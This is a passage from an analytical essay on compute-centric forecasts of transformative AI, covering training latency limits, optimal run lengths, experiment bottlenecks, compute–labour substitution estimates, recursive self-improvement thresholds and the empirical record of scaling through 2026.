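Five seconds per step is far above the physical minimum. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) attributes this minimum to latency, the delay before a chip can finish even a tiny calculation or pass on its result. It estimates the latency at about 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs about 400 multiplications in sequence at each step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At that speed, the 54-day run would finish in under an hour.

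The same minimum sets a limit on the size of a three-month run:

1. Three months has room for about 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds.
2. At 4 million tokens a step, the model can train on about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
3. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 4 × 10^14 parameters.
4. Training this model takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Beyond this "latency wall", more chips don't help at all. Because the limit varies with the square of the batch size, the duration and the latency, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust it only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

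The time chips spend exchanging data becomes a problem at a much smaller scale. On H100 chips, efficiency in a three-month run starts to fall noticeably above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Adding chips beyond that point still speeds up the run, but efficiency typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. If engineers cut latency tenfold and made the connections between all chips as fast as those within a single machine, the threshold would rise to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

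Faster growth in batch size would help even more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with compute to the power of 1/6. With a power of about 1/3, which they considered rather optimistic, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^33. Later measurements mostly fall between these two powers. If the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, Bergsma and colleagues' result implies a power of about 0.23, and Schaipp's about 0.28. The plateau that Merrill and colleagues found, if permanent, would put the threshold lower than either assumption does.

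Known training runs are well below these limits. Reflection's pretraining run for Beam used about a six-thousandth of the compute at which efficiency starts to fall on H100s. GPT-4.5 used a little over 10^26 FLOP, roughly two orders of magnitude below that threshold. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach the threshold in about three years and the latency wall in about seven, if training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Funding may limit training runs first, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

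The limits could still affect a forecast. In the worked example with Cotra's three trends, effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP in 2051. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of about 5,000, so the run uses 2 × 10^31 physical FLOP, which is right at the latency wall. The developer could exceed that limit by training for a year instead of three months, since a run four times as long can be 16 times as large.

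With the faster growth rates measured since 2020, the crossing comes in 2032, with a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That run is far below the wall but above the point where efficiency falls. The developer would need two to four times as many chips as the forecast assumes, which would mean a delay of only four to seven months.

Reinforcement learning adds a different delay, because the model takes time to generate each attempt at a task. At 18 milliseconds per token, the speed in the earlier H100 example, an attempt of a million tokens takes five hours. If every adjustment had to wait for such attempts, a four-week run, the length of Beam's reinforcement learning, would allow only about 134 adjustments. Developers can reduce the delay by training on whichever attempts have finished, although some of those will come from an outdated version of the model.

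### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer could accept a longer run, but a competitor who starts later gets better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this to estimate how long a run can sensibly last. Suppose a run must end at time *T*, starts at time *S*, and uses chips whose performance per dollar grows at rate *g*. The compute it gets per dollar is proportional to

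*e*^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*. With hardware improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best run length is 1/0.281, or about 3.6 years. Anything else that improves while the developer waits raises *g* and shortens the best run length.

| What improves over time | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
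| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and spending | 9.1 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| All three, with the same chips throughout | 6.5 months |

The headline figure of 14–15 months comes from the second row. Sevilla and colleagues corrected errors in other rows in 2022 and 2023, and added the 10.2-month case in May 2026. They had reasoned that rising budgets don't matter if a developer can add chips during a run. That holds when only hardware improves, but a developer who starts early is also stuck with older algorithms.

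Epoch AI has since updated the second row, using annual growth of threefold in algorithmic efficiency and 1.35-fold in hardware performance per dollar. These rates give a best training length of 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

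Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so this growth could slow once runs stop getting longer. If runs stopped getting longer in mid-2027 and developers didn't buy extra chips to compensate, effective compute in the faster version of the worked example would grow 7.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and the crossing would come about eight months later.

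Past training runs only partly support the theory. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, examined 95 runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest limit at the time, 5.4 months. But developers weren't choosing run lengths the way the theory assumes. Their chips were on average two and a half years old, and developers with shorter runs didn't get better hardware in return. New chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months usually gains nothing. In a comment on the post, someone from Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

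The limit also depends on how fast the field is moving, because slower progress gives developers a reason to accept longer runs. With Cotra's slower rates of hardware and algorithmic progress, the best length is about 1.8 years. Current runs are shorter than all of these figures except possibly the shortest. Meta's Llama 3 took up to 90 days, and Beam took about seven weeks in all.

### Experiments and the parallelisation penalty

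Researchers also have to wait for results before they can choose what to try next. A new method that needs ten successive rounds of three-week experiments takes at least 30 weeks. Ten times as many chips would let the researchers test ten ideas in each round, but this would save time only if one of those ideas made a later round unnecessary.

Davidson's model has a parallelisation penalty that reduces the benefit of adding researchers. It raises research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling the effort multiplies progress by only about 1.6 (2^0.7). The reviewer who had raised concerns about data also thought this penalty was far too small. He pointed out that Besiroglu (2020), the study cited for the penalty, estimated a power between 0.02 and 0.13 for machine learning and contrasted this with about 0.2 in another study.

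| Power | Progress from 2 times the effort | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Lowering the power from 0.7 to 0.1 means that a hundredfold increase in effort produces a 1.6-fold increase in progress instead of a 25-fold one. This change caused a surprisingly small delay in the model, moving full automation from 2040 to 2045. A forecaster who tried the same change with other settings got a delay of two or three years.

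The reviewer argued that AI research is especially wasteful because rival companies and countries duplicate one another's work and uninformed investors fund hopeless projects. The forecaster replied that most research fields have these problems, though he conceded that AI might attract more hype than any other field.

He also made the more basic objection that the penalty shouldn't apply when the same researchers work faster, because this adds no parallel effort. For example, if coding takes up half of each research cycle and AI automates it, the same researchers work twice as fast. The reviewer answered that faster researchers at different companies would still duplicate one another's work. This is true, but they duplicated it before as well, so it doesn't explain why doubling everyone's speed should less than double progress.

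The coding example also shows why a separate model of elapsed time would be useful. Once coding takes no time, better coding assistants can't shorten the cycle further, because the other half remains. If that half is spent waiting for experiments, the length of the experiments limits research speed, and a penalty on the number of researchers doesn't represent that limit.

### Physical trials

Some results depend on processes that computers can't speed up. Moderna and its partners in the US government settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome becoming public. Regulators authorised it that December, after clinical trials. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

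Robotics is less restricted because many robots can practise at once. A thousand robots can collect 100,000 hours of experience in about four days, but this doesn't show whether a joint will fail after a year of normal use.

Chip production has the most direct effect on a compute forecast. The reviewer of Davidson's report estimated that if TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, lost its factories, other firms would need about 20 months to reach its current level. Cotra's price trend already includes the usual time needed to design chips and build factories, because that time affected past prices too. The objection applies more to Davidson's model, because AI can't speed up hardware research beyond the pace at which engineers can make and test new chips.

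### Shortening the wait

One answer to slow experiments is to run smaller ones. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a rule for one important training setting on small models and found that it still worked for runs with about a thousand times more compute. Merrill and colleagues trained each of their test branches on 2 billion tokens, compared with a full budget of 600 billion. Schaipp reanalysed a batch-size study that had taken nearly a million chip-hours, and Schaipp's formula gave almost the same result from 28% of the training runs.

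These methods predict the best settings for a known design well. They are less dependable for a new design, because its advantage may change with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared transformers with LSTMs. Simulation has a similar weakness. A simulated robot can practise much faster than a real one, but engineers need real trials to find where the simulator is wrong.

AI assistance could shorten the parts of the cycle that people carry out, but there is little outside evidence of how much it has. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, points to AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, two systems that search for better solutions to technical problems, and to AI-assisted entries in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It considers these contributions hard to measure against human effort, and notes that people mostly report successes.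 Computers can also score attempts at such problems quickly, so the successes provide little evidence about research in which each result takes weeks.

A laboratory can count how much code its models write, but that doesn't measure how much sooner a project finishes. METR suggests also looking for acceleration in the capabilities of new models. To attribute any acceleration to AI assistance, an analyst must first estimate how much came from human researchers and from extra training compute. Anthropic attempted this for its own Claude Mythos Preview model in the system card, but outsiders would need the company's internal records to check the estimate. The evidence also arrives late, because a faster research cycle becomes visible in capabilities only after the resulting model exists.

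## Compute as a stand-in for total investment in AI

Researchers, data and elapsed time may all matter as much as compute, but if they grew along with it, a forecaster could still use compute alone to predict when transformative AI will arrive. A company that doubles its number of chips usually also hires people, buys data and runs more experiments. Compute could then predict progress without being its main cause.

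This defence depends on the inputs continuing to grow together. Economic data can show roughly whether they have done so, but are much less informative about what would happen if the inputs stopped growing together.

### Who makes the argument

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay attributed AI progress to compute, human research effort and elapsed time, and thought a forecaster should ideally use all three. The commenter still thought compute deserved "pride of place" because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while labour had grown by only a few. Compute also helps indirectly, since researchers with more of it can run more experiments.

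Epoch AI similarly argues for tracking data centre construction, which it says gives "early, concrete signals about how quickly AI development capacity is expanding". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that compute is a large fraction of a leading laboratory's costs, so it should at least correlate with total spending.

Davidson is more cautious. He explained that his model matches an extrapolation of past trends if research inputs keep growing at their historical rate, but predicts faster progress if that growth speeds up, as he expected it to. He also left out the cost of data, which he called a significant limitation.

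The defence can still hold if compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than labour, because it needs only a steady relationship between the two. Suppose research output is √(*K* × *L*), where *K* is compute and *L* is labour. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and labour 2.5-fold, output rises in proportion to *K*^0.88. A forecaster who looks only at compute will find that exponent in the data and predict correctly. But if labour stops growing, doubling compute will raise output 1.4-fold instead of the 1.8-fold that the old pattern implies.

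### Whether the inputs have grown together

The table adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute to several growth rates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. The Anthropic figures come from its October 2026 share prospectus, as reported by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

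| Input | Annual growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2–3-fold | 2023–2025 |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold | Recent years |
| Training compute of notable models | 4–5-fold | Since 2010 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | About 3-fold | 2025 to 2026, planned |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 3.8-fold | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |

Economists would combine such series by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies. Of the money each spent on staff and compute for research and development (R&D), a little under three-quarters went to compute. If compute gets three-quarters of the weight and grows 3.3-fold a year, and staff gets the rest and grows 2.5-fold, total research input grows about 3.1-fold a year. A forecaster who used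 compute alone would overestimate total research input by only about 40% after five years.

This evidence gives the defence decent support, though the weights come from two fairly small companies and the staff figures include people who do no research. It also does not cover data as an input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found almost no estimates of what laboratories spend on data, so outsiders cannot check whether that input has kept pace.

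Training compute is a worse stand-in than the total stock of chips. It grows 4.5-fold a year, so after five years it has grown by nearly seven times as large a factor as the combined index. Forecasters can correct for a steady gap of this kind, but not for one that changes unexpectedly.

### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Compute-centric forecasts usually count the compute in a final training run, the one that produces the released model. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. GPT-4.5's final run was probably the most expensive of that period. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the R&D total even at the high end.

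*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses that estimate to put all of OpenAI's final runs at 9.6% of its R&D compute spending. It puts the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, or 12.2% without MiniMax's video models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

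Final training runs can be a small share of AI investment without distorting a forecast, as long as that share stays constant. But GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A forecast that measured investment by final training runs would have shown a fall in a year when spending on R&D compute was projected to nearly double. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training, so this gap may have been temporary.

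Laboratories have also started using compute to replace their own programmers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* had predicted that, as research became automated, the leading company would use 35% of its compute for experiments and 5–10% to run AI researchers.

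Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use made up at least half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least two-thirds a year later. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides that compute between training and research. Outsiders can therefore follow the total fairly well, but they can't see when a company moves compute between uses.

### How far labour can replace compute

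How much a change in the mix of inputs matters depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its compute per researcher by σ%.

A standard formula with equal weights on compute and labour is

Research effort = (½ *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

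At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*). Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and then gets ten times the labour but no more compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, so effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times its old level.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
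| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Compute and researchers are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, compute becomes a bottleneck, because adding researchers can't raise research effort beyond a limit set by the amount of compute.

Compute is most reliable as a proxy for total investment in AI when labour can't easily substitute for it. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is close to zero and compute is the scarcer input, compute remains a good guide even when labour grows much faster, because research effort can't rise without more compute. If the elasticity is 2, a surge in labour speeds up research even when the amount of compute stays the same.

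More researchers can design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but they eventually have to test their ideas at scale. Davidson set the value in his model for how far researchers can substitute for compute largely by a thought experiment. It seemed to him that billions of copies of the smartest people, running at 100 times human speed, could accelerate research a great deal.

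### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what laboratories buy. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The simpler version of the model has two inputs, compute and labour. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased their compute per employee by a larger factor than the relative price fell. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so the two inputs are strong substitutes.

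Their other version counts the experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, since a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Large models have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without these experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

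Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. In the version with large experiments, this assumes that the number of experiments a company can run never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the regression, so its close fit (it explains 98% of the variation) isn't reassuring. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would cancel out if it were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

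The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements, even though Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar under every check they tried.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software intelligence explosion without more chips is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, discoveries would have to make later discoveries so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

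### The compute behind past inventions

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then calculated the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. (He works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who tested Platt's law.)

Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including all the comparison runs, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, could still have developed about half of the 36.

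Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the amount used rose 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. But the compute used to train the largest models grew 4–5-fold a year, so these experiments shrank relative to those models. This is evidence against the idea that useful research always requires experiments near the frontier, and it favours the higher estimate of the elasticity.

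However, Barnett counted only published successes. His totals omit failed attempts, the work of companies that keep their methods secret, and many of the later tests that showed an invention still worked at scale. The retraining experiments also suggest that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, so its inventors could find it with little compute, but developers needed far more to get most of the benefit. Barnett also expects innovations to require more compute over time. If his trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

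### When compute slows or AI does the research

Growth in compute could slow while companies keep hiring. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building faster would require dramatic economic changes. Local opposition is another obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

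Suppose compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year while labour still grows 2.5-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, growth in research effort eventually falls to the rate of the slower input, and a forecast based on compute stays roughly right. If the elasticity is above 1, growth in research effort eventually approaches the rate of the faster input. The forecast could then be far too pessimistic, because after five years compute would have grown about 8-fold and labour 98-fold.

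AI that does research breaks the relationship in a different way. Whitfill and Wu write the labour available to a company as

Labour = human researchers + (algorithm quality × compute for running AI) / compute per AI researcher

If better algorithms double the first term in the brackets, the company gets twice as many AI researchers from the same chips. A count of physical compute would miss this gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates it from the gain that comes when more capable AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. The paper's model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so it can't show whether those limits would cancel the gain from better algorithms.

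Laboratories are trying to bring this about. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that improves AI.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, calculates when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Three quantities multiplied together have to exceed 1:

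- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have been about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1.
- Better algorithms raise capability by an estimated 6.5, in units based on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- The remaining quantity is the extra research effort that one more index point produces. It has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

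Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's models had made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 index points. Cunningham and his co-authors think this figure is very likely too high, but even so it implies a gain of only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. They also think the effect of each point is growing.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast research inputs and algorithmic efficiency grow. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the engineers' figure would exceed. If research inputs have also grown faster because companies now run so many coding models, the threshold rises again. Cunningham and his co-authors found no data on what laboratories spend on running AI for research, so outsiders can't yet choose between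 these values.

### What past correlation cannot show

The commenter who wanted to give compute the most prominence conceded that if compute and labour had risen in perfect correlation, it would be impossible to tell from the record which contributed more. Separating their contributions would require other evidence, such as results from running old software on new machines.

For example, a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute. With the old software and modern hardware, it could have spent far less than a thousandth as much money as the winner, so hardware looks more important by this measure. But the person who made the comparison pointed out that no practical amount of hardware would bring the 1995 software up to the level of 2015, which makes software look more important.

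*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure the difference in progress. This would be expensive, so the paper also suggests asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

To measure the elasticity, someone has to vary compute and labour separately. In the formula for research effort, doubling both inputs doubles effort at every elasticity, so a laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5 and one with an elasticity of 2 would have identical histories as long as their inputs grew in step. Increasing labour alone tenfold would then raise effort 1.8-fold at the first laboratory and 4.3-fold at the second.

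## The bitter lesson and the observed returns on scale

Defenders of compute-centric forecasts also cite the history behind the bitter lesson and the steady improvement of language models as developers scaled them up. This is good evidence that compute matters, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement compute caused and whether current methods will keep improving with more compute.

### What Sutton claimed

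The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit computation have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of a task. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers usually work as if they will always have the same amount, so they build what people know about the task into their systems. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and a general method using much more computation then does better.

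His first case is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. In vision, early methods looked for edges and simple shapes, while modern networks build in only convolution, which applies the same filter across the whole image, and a few similar assumptions.

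Sutton's argument is about which methods perform best as compute grows, and he chose cases in which the scalable method had already outperformed the alternatives. He didn't predict when human-level AI would arrive, estimate the compute it would take, or claim that any one architecture would be enough. Search and learning, the two kinds of method he thought could scale without limit, include far more than the transformer.

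A forecaster who accepts the bitter lesson can still extrapolate from the wrong method. Deep learning later replaced the statistical models that had won in speech recognition, so an estimate based on how those models scaled would have been of little use.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, answered a week later that successful systems still depended on human ingenuity, though in different places. People designed convolution so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in an image. He thought that making the network learn this for itself would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture, set up the training and label the data. His example was a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that error, because people know that stop signs are red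 and can recognise a colour under different lighting. If researchers fix the problem with a specially constructed dataset, they are still building in that knowledge themselves.

Sutton's essay lists convolution among the things that vision researchers kept, so he and Brooks disagree mainly about how much human design matters. Brooks wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including human work, which is still a substantial expense at companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai.

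Brooks also warned that Moore's law was slowing and that the power needed for ever-larger networks made the approach impractical. Training compute has nevertheless kept growing four- to fivefold a year, largely because developers have spent more and trained for longer. He was right that the cost would exclude university departments from the largest projects.

### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

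| Model | Date | Capabilities Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Epoch's estimate using data to September 2026 is 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher, so progress on this measure hasn't slowed.

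Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though METR later corrected its method and cut some recent values by up to 20%. Other estimates from 2026 are around four months.

The series has reached the limit of METR's tests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators also need enough longer tasks, ones the model usually fails. Without them, a result of "at least 16 hours" could mean that a model is slightly better than its predecessor or vastly better.

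Losing track of the growth rate can shift a forecast by about two years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, calculated that going from o1's 39 minutes to a month of work would take about eight doublings. At the older rate of one doubling every 218 days, that would take 4.8 years, until late 2029. At one doubling every four months, it would take 2.7 years, until August 2027.

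### How much of the gain comes from compute

Neither series isolates the effect of compute, because developers also improve the algorithms and data for each new model and often let it use more test-time compute. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index with about 2.5 times the training compute. If compute were the only cause, a tenfold increase would add 61 points. The same calculation gives only about 22 points if compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and the score rises by 14 or 15 points.

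The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can be used to roughly divide capability gains between compute and algorithmic progress. By these estimates, compute accounts for about 46% of the gain in a year when training compute grows 4.5-fold, but only about 18% of the gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5. These shares are uncertain because compute and calendar time usually increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically.

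Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to hold the method fixed by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and found that

log(horizon) = constant + 0.454 × log(training compute)

Ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. Returns showed signs of diminishing at the top of that range, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

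At that slope, the extra training compute in GPT-5 would make its horizon only 1.5 times as long as GPT-4's, but the measured horizon was 61 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, which raises the predicted gain over the 29 months between the two models to sixfold. The top of their range, about 37-fold a year, would more than explain the rest. Another likely explanation is that GPT-5 reasons at length before answering, while the Llama and Qwen models in the comparison weren't trained to do so.

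Whitfill and colleagues also ask what would happen if growth in compute slowed. In their model,

growth in horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

where each term is a logarithmic growth rate. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so that efficiency grows in proportion to it. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate halves the growth of time horizons.

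Under this assumption, all the gain depends on compute, even the part that the equation attributes to algorithms. The assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth reducing the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028.

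| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why such a slowdown is likely. Investors will probably want to see returns before paying for the next step, and larger projects take longer to turn into products. In its 2025 paper, METR also expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but thought developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

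The recent record doesn't fit the proportional model well. OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, roughly 3.3-fold a year. When time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold a year, so under the model research compute should also have sped up to about eightfold a year. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has recently grown three- to fourfold a year, and cheaper hardware might raise the growth in compute itself to four- or fivefold. Something else probably accelerated the growth of time horizons, and reasoning training is the obvious candidate. If so, slower compute growth might not slow progress by the same proportion, although reasoning models also need a great deal of compute.

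### What critics predicted

Early critics of scaling underestimated it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the consensus was that it was disappointing. OpenAI had trained a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 and got only moderate increases in benchmark scores.

The complaint about efficiency was reasonable. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, a method that needed 70 times the resources for a perceptible improvement would be considered a failure to scale. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, a 70-fold increase in compute removes only about a third of the error that training can remove. But an inefficient method can still keep improving, and small reductions in error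 have accompanied large gains in what models can do.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky made the more specific prediction that the "exact GPT architecture", scaled to Cotra's estimate of human size, would plateau at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody has run that test, which would take a model about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. He expected the plateau to begin early, though, so smaller models provide some evidence.

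GPT-4.5 is the most informative of them, because OpenAI trained it with several hundred times the compute of GPT-3 and didn't train it to reason at length. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-4.5's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. So the error doesn't seem to have levelled off where Yudkowsky expected.

GPT-4.5 did disappoint in other respects. In 2024, Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* passed on reports from OpenAI employees that Orion, the model later released as GPT-4.5, had improved far less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. OpenAI eventually discontinued GPT-4.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this case to warn that scaling laws predict technical measures such as error, and that improvements in these measures may not translate into economic value. This is a serious gap for forecasts of transformative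 AI, which have to predict economic effects.

Whether later systems have the same architecture depends on which changes count. Most are still transformers that first learn to predict text by gradient descent, and in Gundlach's experiments the refinements made since 2017 barely changed the rate at which error falls with compute. Developers have changed the training that follows much more, adding large amounts of reinforcement learning, so GPT-5 isn't a test of the prediction.

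Yudkowsky was wrong to expect little from mixture-of-experts, which DeepSeek-V3 and Beam both use. He described it as training a large model in separate pieces on fewer examples, but developers train the experts together on trillions of tokens. However, he mentioned the method to illustrate a broader prediction, that researchers would find approaches that take less compute than training an entire brain-sized network, and the method's success supports that prediction.

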